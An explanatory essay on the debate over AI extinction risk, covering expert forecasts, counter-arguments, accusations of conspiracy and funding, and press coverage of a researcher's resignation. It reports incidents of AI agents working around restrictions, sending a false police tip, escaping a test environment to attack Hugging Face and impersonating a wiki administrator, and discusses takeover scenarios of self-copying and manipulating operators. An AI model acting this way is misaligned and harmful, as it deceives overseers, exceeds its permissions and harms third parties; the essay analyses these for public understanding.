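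The alleged contradiction is a weaker objection. A skilled fraudster understands the law and breaks it anyway, and an AI system could likewise understand what its makers wanted without having any motive to do it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has said that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She may be right, but that is a prediction about such systems, and someone can deny it without contradiction. The Midas story is now a poor analogy, because language models usually understand what people mean by a request. The difficulty now seems to lie less in wording the request than in training a system to act on it reliably.

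A warning doesn't need extraordinary proof to justify an investigation, but it is reasonable to demand proof, or something closer to it, before a permanent ban.

Koçak and colleagues also compared the arguments of optimists and pessimists across hundreds of Fridman's interviews. In the dispute over existential risk, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements were about forecasts or about what causes what. Only 19% were about present facts and 11% about values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the individual cases fit this pattern. The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards as they go, and thinks that well-behaved systems could be used against rogue ones. Yampolskiy replies that a mistake of this kind allows no second chance.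 Time and research could at least settle how gradually AI improves.

### Predictions and incidents

Some forecasts about AI capability can already be checked against events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 30% or lower. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved with a proof found using AI.

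A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is about 6% a year, so the median expert would have been surprised to see it happen so soon. Forecasts about software may also have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected AI to succeed by 2030 at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. By December 2026 the leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though perhaps not yet 80% of the time.

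These results support the first step of the argument and make the experts' estimates for rapid progress more relevant than those for slow progress. They provide little evidence about the other steps, since a system can prove a theorem without having goals.

Some evidence about goals and control comes from accidents. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that the company's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually a model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to press reports.

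Instrumental convergence predicts something like this, because a restriction is an obstacle to finishing a task. The incidents also show that a developer can take months to notice what its system has done. But they don't show that Claude had a lasting goal, tried to preserve itself or could have resisted its developers. Anthropic considered the harm minimal, and it was able to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

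People who think AI is an ordinary technology with ordinary faults would also have expected such incidents. If such incidents were 95% likely under the extinction argument and 70% likely under the ordinary view, they should raise a 5% estimate of the risk to only about 7%. A model that repeatedly misled its monitors to avoid retraining, without being told to, would be much harder to explain as an ordinary fault.

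Axios lists what AI would still have needed for a loss of control in September 2026, including much better long-term planning and the ability to resist shutdown.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also considered a serious AI accident much more likely than a global catastrophe. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Their estimates for a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity by the same year were between 1% and 5%. More accidents on the scale of the false police tip would be consistent with either forecast.

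### Three popular counter-arguments

Many critics don't directly dispute the steps in the argument for AI catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three of these critics' arguments from newspapers, interviews and blogs, and reject all three as reasons to neglect the risk. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper isn't neutral, but it sets out each premise clearly enough for readers to judge.

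The distraction argument holds that talk of extinction feeds hype, lets technology executives dominate the debate and draws attention away from present harms such as biased software and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues answer that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment. They also point to California in 2024, where the governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They concede that some distraction is possible, and their evidence cannot rule it out, because nobody knows how much attention present harms would have received otherwise. But the argument is about how people should spend their time, and it does not show that AI is any less dangerous.

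The **human frailty** argument holds that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious. On this view, society already has good reasons to restrain such people, so it needn't spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which human failings matter most. They add that if every possible mistake counts as human frailty, the claim is true of all technology and gives no guidance about AI. Their reply seems right, although the human frailty argument points to some useful precautions, such as protecting employees who report dangers, that would help whether or not superintelligence arrives.

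Some critics argue that people could stop a dangerous AI before it caused a catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Other critics say an AI system would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, so people would have many chances to intervene. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't simply notice the danger and turn the computers off.

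Swoboda and colleagues think it would be too late to stop a superintelligence once it existed, since it could copy itself, hack into infrastructure and manipulate its operators. They are more hopeful about earlier decisions, but warn that developers may not recognise a dangerous system in time and that competition discourages them from stopping. No leading company joined the pause proposed in 2023.

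Their reply about late intervention relies heavily on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. It is unsurprising that people can't outwit a system that is, by definition, better at outwitting than they are. People might still be able to stop a system that was only somewhat better at some things, so the argument's strength depends on how long AI stays at that stage, which LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about.

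Governments can restrict access to a particular AI model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, after Anthropic had released both. The institute's experts gave only a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

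### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of extinction make speculation look precise. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Nobody has a record of past AI takeovers or a comparable theory of how AI will develop, so forecasters rely on personal judgment. They can't demonstrate skill at predicting an event that happens at most once.

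The surveys give them plenty of support. Researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and a change of wording moved other forecasts by decades. The Riemann hypothesis suggests that experts can misjudge even the near future of AI, although in that case they underestimated it.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is very small. They are much more critical of restrictions on AI development, and think these could increase the risk. In a reader comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. This is a good reply to that part of their case, though Englander adds that it doesn't show that restrictions are right either.

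AI Impacts replies more broadly that a government deciding whether to regulate AI is already acting on a guess about the risk, and may as well state the guess so that other people can criticise it. Even if every number in the surveys is badly wrong, they still refute the claim that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously. But AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are rough, and recommends analysing the danger more carefully rather than acting on the exact figures.

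The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because many decisions don't require an exact figure. An official might think the chance that the warning is sound is between 3% and 15%. On the illustrative costs given earlier, a funded study is worthwhile throughout that range, but a ban is not. The official could therefore pay for better-disguised tests and require companies to report incidents promptly without settling on a more precise estimate. If the range were 3% to 60%, the case for a ban would depend on the true figure, and averaging researchers' guesses would be a poor way to decide.

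## Accusations of conspiracy in the AI risk debate

People who disagree about the danger from AI often accuse one another of bad faith. Critics of the warnings say that companies use them as advertising, or that a few rich donors pay for them. Some people who accept the warnings say that companies know more about the danger than they admit.

Most of these accusations have a weak version, in which people share a funder or profit from saying something they sincerely believe, and a strong version, in which they knowingly deceive the public. Accusers tend to offer evidence for the weak version and then talk as though they had proved the strong one.

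| Accusation | Weak version | Strong version | Who would have to keep the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in AGI is a conspiracy theory | Believers keep moving the date and expect salvation | None | Nobody |
| Extinction talk is marketing | Companies profit from warnings they believe | Executives warn of a danger they think is imaginary | Leaders of several rival companies |
| The warnings are a coordinated campaign | Groups share donors and publicists | Organisers spread fears they know to be false | Donors and the staff of many groups |
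| Companies hide the danger | Companies disclose incidents late | Companies conceal evidence of a threat to many lives | Perhaps a few dozen people at one company |

### A conspiracy theory without conspirators

Will Douglas Heaven's *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), an article in MIT Technology Review, compares believers in AGI with conspiracy theorists. Heaven writes that the believers keep revising the date of its arrival, think they have seen a truth that outsiders miss, and expect AGI to transform or save the world. He also argues that the belief suits technology companies and draws money and talent away from more tangible problems.

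None of this amounts to a plot, because companies that profit from belief in AGI do so openly, in advertisements and presentations to investors. Heaven uses the term "conspiracy theory" much as Napolitano and Reuter's participants did when they applied it to the story about aliens and the Inca temple, and he concedes that the analogy is imperfect. The headline of the Genetic Literacy Project's *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025), a partial repost on a biotechnology site, omits this concession and dismisses that fear as "just another conspiracy theory". Heaven had written about a belief that many people hold with enthusiasm, but the new headline presents it as a fear.

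His complaint about dates is partly right. Elon Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest person by the end of 2025, and it wasn't. But forecasters should change their dates when they get new evidence. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the median date for machines that could outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, whereas failed prophecies are usually postponed. It would be more worrying if a forecaster missed several dates and was just as confident about the next one.

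Heaven quotes Shannon Vallor, a technology ethicist at the University of Edinburgh, as saying that people used to talk about the computer age, then the internet age, and now the AI age. The repetition is a reason to be tired of such announcements, but computers and the internet both changed the world a great deal.

The promise of salvation is even weaker evidence, because it describes the believers rather than the machines. A laboratory may find a cure for cancer even if some people's longing for one is quasi-religious. The vagueness of "AGI" is a more serious problem, since a believer can always say that the latest system does or doesn't count. Forecasters can avoid this problem by naming a task in advance, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with the Millennium Prize Problems.

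### Extinction as a sales pitch

Critics on the left and the right have accused AI companies of using warnings of catastrophe to impress investors, since a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. They have also accused the companies of using these warnings to persuade governments to pass rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

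The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a mild version of the first accusation. The institute, a research group that criticises the power of technology companies, writes that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. There is good evidence for this. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The two men helped found OpenAI that December.

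But the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings are a deliberate lie. Altman had no AI product to sell in May 2015, and he was writing privately. Earlier that year he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He may believe something different now, and a fear that began as sincere can become convenient once a company depends on it.

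Private documents are better evidence of whether the warnings are sincere than the absence of a whistleblower. If 500 people at rival companies knew that the warnings were false, Grimes's leak model, with a rate of four in a million per person per year, would give only about a 2% chance of exposure within ten years. Emails in which executives laughed at the danger they described in public would be strong evidence of deception, but private expressions of worry, like those in Altman's emails, count against it.

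Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* summarises a Noema essay about who benefits from making people believe that AGI is coming. The essay argues that choices about funding and attention have manufactured the sense that superintelligence is inevitable, while people overlook harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. It is fair to ask who benefits, but blaming whoever benefits is also a step in Boudry's recipe for inventing a conspiracy theory, and a forecast can be right even if someone benefits from it.

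On the right, the complaint is more often about regulation. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* presents the warnings of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as a pitch for government control of AI. Coxon did want governments to slow AI down, but he was open about this aim and argued on television for international cooperation. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he told Axios he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he wouldn't profit if his statements raised the company's value.

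David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, had made the charge against Anthropic itself in October 2025. He accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules for their own benefit, and it doesn't require anyone to lie about the risk. Suppose a new law makes every AI developer spend $50 million a year on safety tests:

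| Developer's annual revenue | Cost of the tests as a share of revenue | With an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 5% | 5% |
| $50 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Sacks that the company had supported exempting developers with revenue below $500 million from a California safety law. Without the exemption, the largest company might willingly pay to comply, because the law would ruin its smallest competitor. This is a good answer for start-ups, but it doesn't fully answer the charge, because a company with $1 billion in revenue would still bear a much heavier burden than the largest one.

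Another way to test the accusation is to compare what companies say with what they lobby for. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. But TIME reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor later vetoed. Anthropic asked for changes to the same bill, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

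Judging by its record in those years, OpenAI more likely wanted credit for worrying than strict rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic's record fits the charge of regulatory capture somewhat better, but it also fits a company that believed its own warnings, and neither record shows that anyone was pretending to worry.

If executives would have warned about extinction whether or not they believed it was a risk, their warnings are not evidence of either danger or safety. A reader who distrusts the executives can ignore their warnings and look at incidents, experiments, and the judgments of researchers with no financial stake in AI.

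### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks blames public fear of AI on what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Fortune (2025), he argued on X in November 2025 that distrust of AI wasn't organic. Fortune described his accusation as a "$1 billion plot" by a shadow network of billionaires, though the word "plot" was Fortune's own. Sacks had relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping the think tanks and charities concerned with AI catastrophe. This kind of mapping can show that two groups have the same donor, but not that either group disbelieves what it says.

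The billionaires Fortune named were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Both have supported effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with a given amount of money. Bankman-Fried did pay for work on AI risk, but Moskovitz's money is much more important, because FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and Bankman-Fried could hardly have been financing public distrust three years later.

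To show that donors manufactured the distrust, Sacks would need evidence that people would otherwise have trusted AI. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. In 2023, the letters warning of catastrophe were published and millions of people began using ChatGPT, so either could explain the rise. If people who had never heard of the extinction argument distrusted AI just as much, donors would be a poor explanation. Many Americans also object to data centres because they use so much electricity, a concern people can form from their own bills without any influence from donors.

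Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, replied to an earlier version of the accusation in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast*. He called Sacks's talk of an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex" a hallucination, which is more an insult than a rebuttal. He was more careful on a related subject. He thought many of Sacks's arguments for a particular international deal were nonsense but accepted that the deal itself might serve American interests. Safety groups' warnings should be judged the same way, since a warning may be correct even if it is badly argued or heavily funded.

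According to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*, Sacks and his co-hosts on the All-In podcast went further in September 2026, suggesting that the sudden alarm about AI was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the coming elections and growing competition from open-source AI. Companies that sell access to their models have a motive to make freely available ones look dangerous. That motive is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that anyone planned to mislead the public, as a psychological operation requires.

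Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), posted on X on 24 September, seemed to offer some evidence of coordination. It alleged that the public relations firm DEY. had booked Coxon's interviews. DEY. represents many prominent people in AI safety. One source said the firm had also booked another well-known critic of AI, Nate Soares, for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. Coxon had said that he wasn't working with any outside organisation.

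The allegation rests on anonymous sources, and readers can't tell whether those sources are independent of one another. Pirate Wires is itself connected to the industry through its founder, Mike Solana, who has worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. If the report is right, Coxon was not fully candid about who was helping him, which would be a reason to check his other statements about himself. But it would be weak evidence of a psychological operation, because cancer charities also use publicists to book interviews, and campaigns that want attention normally plan their timing.

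### Who pays whom

The best-documented part of Sacks's accusation is about money. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away their fortune mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The organization has funded research on AI safety, groups that campaign for regulation, and training for people who want to work on AI policy.

It has also funded AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, which produced much of the best-known evidence about what experts think of the risk. That doesn't make the surveys fraudulent, since more than a thousand researchers answered AI Impacts' question about extinction and a funder couldn't dictate their answers. But a funder can influence which questions researchers ask and which results get publicity, so it is useful that other teams have surveyed the same profession. One such survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues,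 found that few researchers named extinction as their main worry.

Coefficient Giving also has close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early Anthropic investor. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These facts are public, and reporters should probably mention them when they quote a group funded by Coefficient Giving on whether Anthropic's rivals are reckless.

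Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article in a partisan newsletter, traces the funding behind reporters in newsrooms. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters who spend up to two years at outlets such as Bloomberg, NBC News and The Guardian, and it gets a significant part of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Tarbell says that its donors have no say in what the reporters write. Editors at the outlets also decide what to publish, but they can only choose among stories that reporters have time to cover. Funding more reporters on AI may well lead to more stories about its dangers, even if the donors never suggest any.

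The totals are much less reliable. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a New York Post article excerpted on bubbles.town. The spending figure is almost six times the $1 billion in Sacks's accusation, so the two critics were probably counting different things. Coefficient Giving also funds malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and other causes, and a total that included those grants would greatly exaggerate the spending on AI.

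According to the same report, donations to candidates and political groups totaled more than $611 million, and 99.8% of the candidates were Democrats. Even if these figures are accurate, Moskovitz was giving large sums to Democrats long before AI was an election issue. To measure a campaign about AI, the Bull Moose Project would have to separate the donations related to AI from the rest.

The industry also spends heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes candidates who favour strict regulation of AI. Nathan Leamer, who complains in the New York Post article about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism", runs the fund's advocacy arm, Build American AI.

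Companies also lobby directly. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying the US government in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Meta spent about $24 million, though that covered all its federal lobbying, not just AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards. Two leading AI companies, or people at the top of them, were therefore funding opposite sides of the debate.

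If all the safety groups depended on one donor, a politician who heard the same warning from ten of them should count it as far fewer than ten opinions. The same goes for ten trade associations financed by the same companies. The politician still has to find out whether the warning is true. Knowing who funds a group doesn't help determine whether people could control a superintelligent machine, just as proof that Soviet spies had invented nuclear winter would not have shown how high smoke rises.

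### Trump's "hoax"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk supported him. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that Trump replied two days later with six posts on his social network, Truth Social. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the claims that AI would destroy the world and that robots would march into American cities. He called these claims even wilder than the investigation into his links with Russia or the "Global Warming Scam". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

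Trump also described a "SICK conspiracy", which news organisations interpreted in different ways. RTL Today described it as a conspiracy against AI and data centres by "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". Basu reported that Trump was including the industry's own warnings in a conspiracy to sabotage America and his legacy, and that he accused Democrats of stoking the panic. The difference matters because someone who opposes a data centre over its electricity use may think the extinction argument is silly.

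On either reading, Trump didn't say who had invented the danger or when. A hoax about extinction would need more participants than Democrats and Amodei. It would have to include Altman and Musk, who run companies that compete with Anthropic and with each other, and Musk had sued Altman's company. It would also have to include Volker Türk, the United Nations' human rights chief, who called on the same Monday for urgent action against "unprecedented risks". Anyone who keeps adding such people to the plot runs into the problem Keeley described, of having to distrust more and more sources to save one story. A simpler explanation is that they had all read the same news. OpenAI had recently reported that its experimental models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers store code.

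They could all be wrong about what the incident meant, but that would be a shared mistake rather than a conspiracy. Trump could have argued that they were mistaken by explaining why the models posed little danger. Instead, he argued against the idea of marching robots, which the usual argument for AI catastrophe doesn't require.

Trump raised one good question when he asked why AI companies would seek regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he was right about the effect, the warnings were terrible marketing, and the sharp fall in stock prices that accompanied the alarm also suggests that they were. The companies might have expected the rules to be milder than Trump did, or to hurt their competitors more, or they might have believed their own warnings.

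He also said that the United States must not lose an AI race with China, according to RTL Today. This argument is about the consequences of slowing down, and it doesn't depend on the danger being a hoax. People can weigh those consequences against the danger, and disagree about how large the danger is, without accusing anyone of treason.

### What companies don't disclose

Heaven's argument requires no conspirators, but of the accusations that allege a secret, the charge that companies hide danger requires the fewest. A company can keep an incident quiet if the few employees who know about it say nothing, and it can use contracts to discourage them from speaking. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened to take away departing employees' vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and that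 he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then stopped using the clause.

*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes a possible case of late disclosure. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks together. On 26 May they began posing as one of the site's administrators. One account's name looked identical to the administrator's because a Cyrillic letter had replaced the Latin "e". The incident became public only in early September, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for many months.

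If so, the weak version of the charge is true in this case. The strong version would require evidence that OpenAI kept quiet because it had recognised a grave danger. It might instead have kept quiet out of embarrassment, or because it was still working out what had happened. Moody himself objects to calling such agents "rogue" because he thinks the word makes software sound too much like a person. OpenAI did disclose the attack on Hugging Face, which was at least as embarrassing, and Anthropic published its own account of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, though about two months late. These disclosures are evidence that neither company was determined to conceal every sign of danger.

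This accusation is more relevant to the risk than the others. The wiki incident is evidence about how AI agents behave, and outsiders who don't hear about such incidents will tend to underestimate how often they happen. But an agent that impersonates an administrator to finish a task may still be far from able to resist its developers, so even many hidden incidents of this kind would only modestly raise the chance of extinction.

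The charges that AI companies exaggerate danger and that the same companies hide it are compatible, because they can be about different dangers. A company sounds important when it warns that some future system might overpower humanity, but it sounds careless, and may get sued, if it reports that its current system broke into somebody's website.

Outsiders can estimate how many incidents a company has not disclosed if they have a second source of information. Suppose the company discloses six incidents in a year, independent investigators find four, and two incidents are on both lists. The company has disclosed half of the incidents the investigators found. If it disclosed the same share of all incidents, the total would be about 12. The two lists contain eight different incidents, so about four would be on neither list. The true number would probably be higher, because a conspicuous incident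 is more likely to end up on both lists. If the investigators kept finding only incidents the company had already reported, that would be good evidence that it wasn't hiding much.

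## News coverage and moderation of AI extinction warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. He said AI's developers sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives were more frightened in private than they sounded in the press.

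Most of Coxon's thread appears in The South First's *‘AI could kill us all by the end of the decade’* (2026). He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but believed they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He hoped American companies would agree to slow down, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he didn't call it fake.

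Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. In a second post, quoted by NDTV, he said he considered the risk from present models low but was worried about future systems that improve themselves. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

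Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026). More senior people had made the same argument at least four times since 2023, by Fortune's count. Forlini suggests that the public was more willing to listen this time because OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face and people were already worried about jobs and data centres.

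### What reporters did with "could"

Coxon hedged his most quoted sentence in two ways. He was reporting what other people believed, and he wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, which is compatible with a chance of 0.1% or of 50%.

Several news organisations kept the "could" in Coxon's warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the sentence almost in full. AFP's report, published as The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), and CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026) both had the word in their headlines. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, also kept the condition that AI could become extraordinarily dangerous *if* developers fail to solve basic safety problems. PBS and Fortune (2026) made the warning milder than Coxon had. They reported that some people working on AI believed it "could threaten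 human life", a phrase that also covers risks far smaller than extinction.

Reporters were less careful about the date and about whose belief it was. The headline on Forlini's article said Coxon claimed that AI could kill everyone "by 2030", though he had written about what his colleagues believed. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, apparently added Hubinger's ten years to the current date and attributed the result to Coxon. That headline also called Coxon a safety researcher, which sounds more authoritative on this subject than his actual field, pretraining. TMZ kept "could" in its headline, *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026), but promised readers a date.

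The clearest examples of writers dropping the word "could" come from critics. Prévost (2026) summed up the French coverage in the title *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all"). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) responded to CNN's interview with Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, whose full title ends "by 2030". Someone who gives extinction by 2030 a 2% chance could agree with both that title and Coxon's sentence. Newport went furthest in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which presents Hubinger's risk estimate as a threat. These few prominent examples don't show how often journalists in general dropped the word.

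Combining Coxon's date with Hubinger's percentage would also be a mistake. If the chance is 10% over ten years and the risk is the same every year, the chance by the end of 2030 is about 4%. It would be lower if most of the risk comes later, as Hubinger's remark about present models suggests. But Hubinger said "more than 10%", so the chance could also be higher.

The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) makes a similar point about dates in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*. Someone who predicts dangerous capabilities by 2030 needs separate arguments to show that a company will deploy them, that safeguards will fail, and that everyone will die, all by the same year. Davila Montenegro thinks the danger is worth investigating but sees no basis for telling the public that extinction within four years is established science.

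### Is an AI researcher an expert on extinction?

The science writer Philip Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger were both sincere, but he criticizes the interviewers in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the recent hacking by an OpenAI model. Ball thinks the interviewer should then have asked whether that was all Coxon had.

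The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. An interviewer who knew this could have pressed Coxon on why he thought a better-secured model would escape too, and how a model that can break into a website would go on to kill everyone.

Even Geoffrey Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, got an easy interview on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September. When he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god." Ball reports this exchange in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, and includes a complaint from the linguist Emily Bender about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball and Bender think journalists have let the AI industry decide who counts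 as an expert on AI.

Marcus draws a more useful distinction. He thinks Coxon is well placed to say what people at the two companies believe, but has no special knowledge of how the wider world would respond to a dangerous machine. Reporters could have divided up the thread on those lines:

| What Coxon wrote | How he could know | What a reporter could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers fear extinction | He worked with some of them | Accounts from other employees |
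| The companies are irresponsible | He may have seen some of the decisions | Documents, dates and names |
| AI is improving quickly | He helped to train it | Results from outside testers |
| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | He can't know this from experience | The steps in the argument, and other people's estimates |

Hubinger and Marks confirmed the claim about developers' fears, at least for Anthropic. Their support is much weaker evidence that the fears are justified, because colleagues who talk every day can easily share a mistake.

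Axios argued that insiders deserve a hearing because they see models the public hasn't seen, but it also told readers that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". That's a good reason to ask insiders what they have seen. The public ought to know if a researcher has watched an unreleased model evade its monitors, but a researcher's job adds little weight to a warning based only on arguments that are already public.

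Ball also objects that nobody asked Hubinger where his number came from. He thinks Hubinger plucked it from thin air, "which is not how probabilities work". Ball is only partly right, because people can reasonably put a number on a personal judgment, as experts do when governments ask them about unprecedented risks. But audiences need to know that the number is a judgment and how it compares with others. One sentence about the Forecasting Research Institute's much lower median estimates would have shown viewers that Hubinger was unusually worried.

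Some critics were careless too. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, wrote that Coxon had reportedly been at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, said four months and mocked how short that was. Both figures are compatible with Coxon's three years in the industry, most of which he spent at OpenAI, but a reader of either article could conclude that he was a beginner. Marcus, who has no sympathy for the extinction argument, complained that people were spreading lies about Coxon's time at Anthropic. Bode also wrote that Coxon's main concern was that software had become sentient, but the thread is about "superhuman" systems that developers might soon build, and doesn't depend on whether they feel anything.

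### Missing steps and missing evidence

Marcus calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd. His main objection, more than the date, is that he has never seen anyone explain well how machines would kill every last person. He accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but says somebody would still have to explain this even if they wanted to take over. The best attempt he knows of is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he found its explanation weak.

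This is a serious objection to claims that extinction is likely, because killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. It is a weaker objection to Coxon's claim about what "could" happen. A loss of control that killed a tenth of humanity would also be a catastrophe, and it would require far fewer steps.

Forlini wanted a different kind of evidence, and objected that Coxon had accused the companies of recklessness without producing emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. A former employee might be able to show that a manager overruled a safety team, even though nobody can supply a document proving that AI will cause extinction in 2030. Reporters could have pressed Coxon for evidence of recklessness without knowing anything about superintelligence. Forlini's complaint that he didn't say what anyone should do was less fair, since his thread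 mentioned agreements to slow down and a temporary ban.

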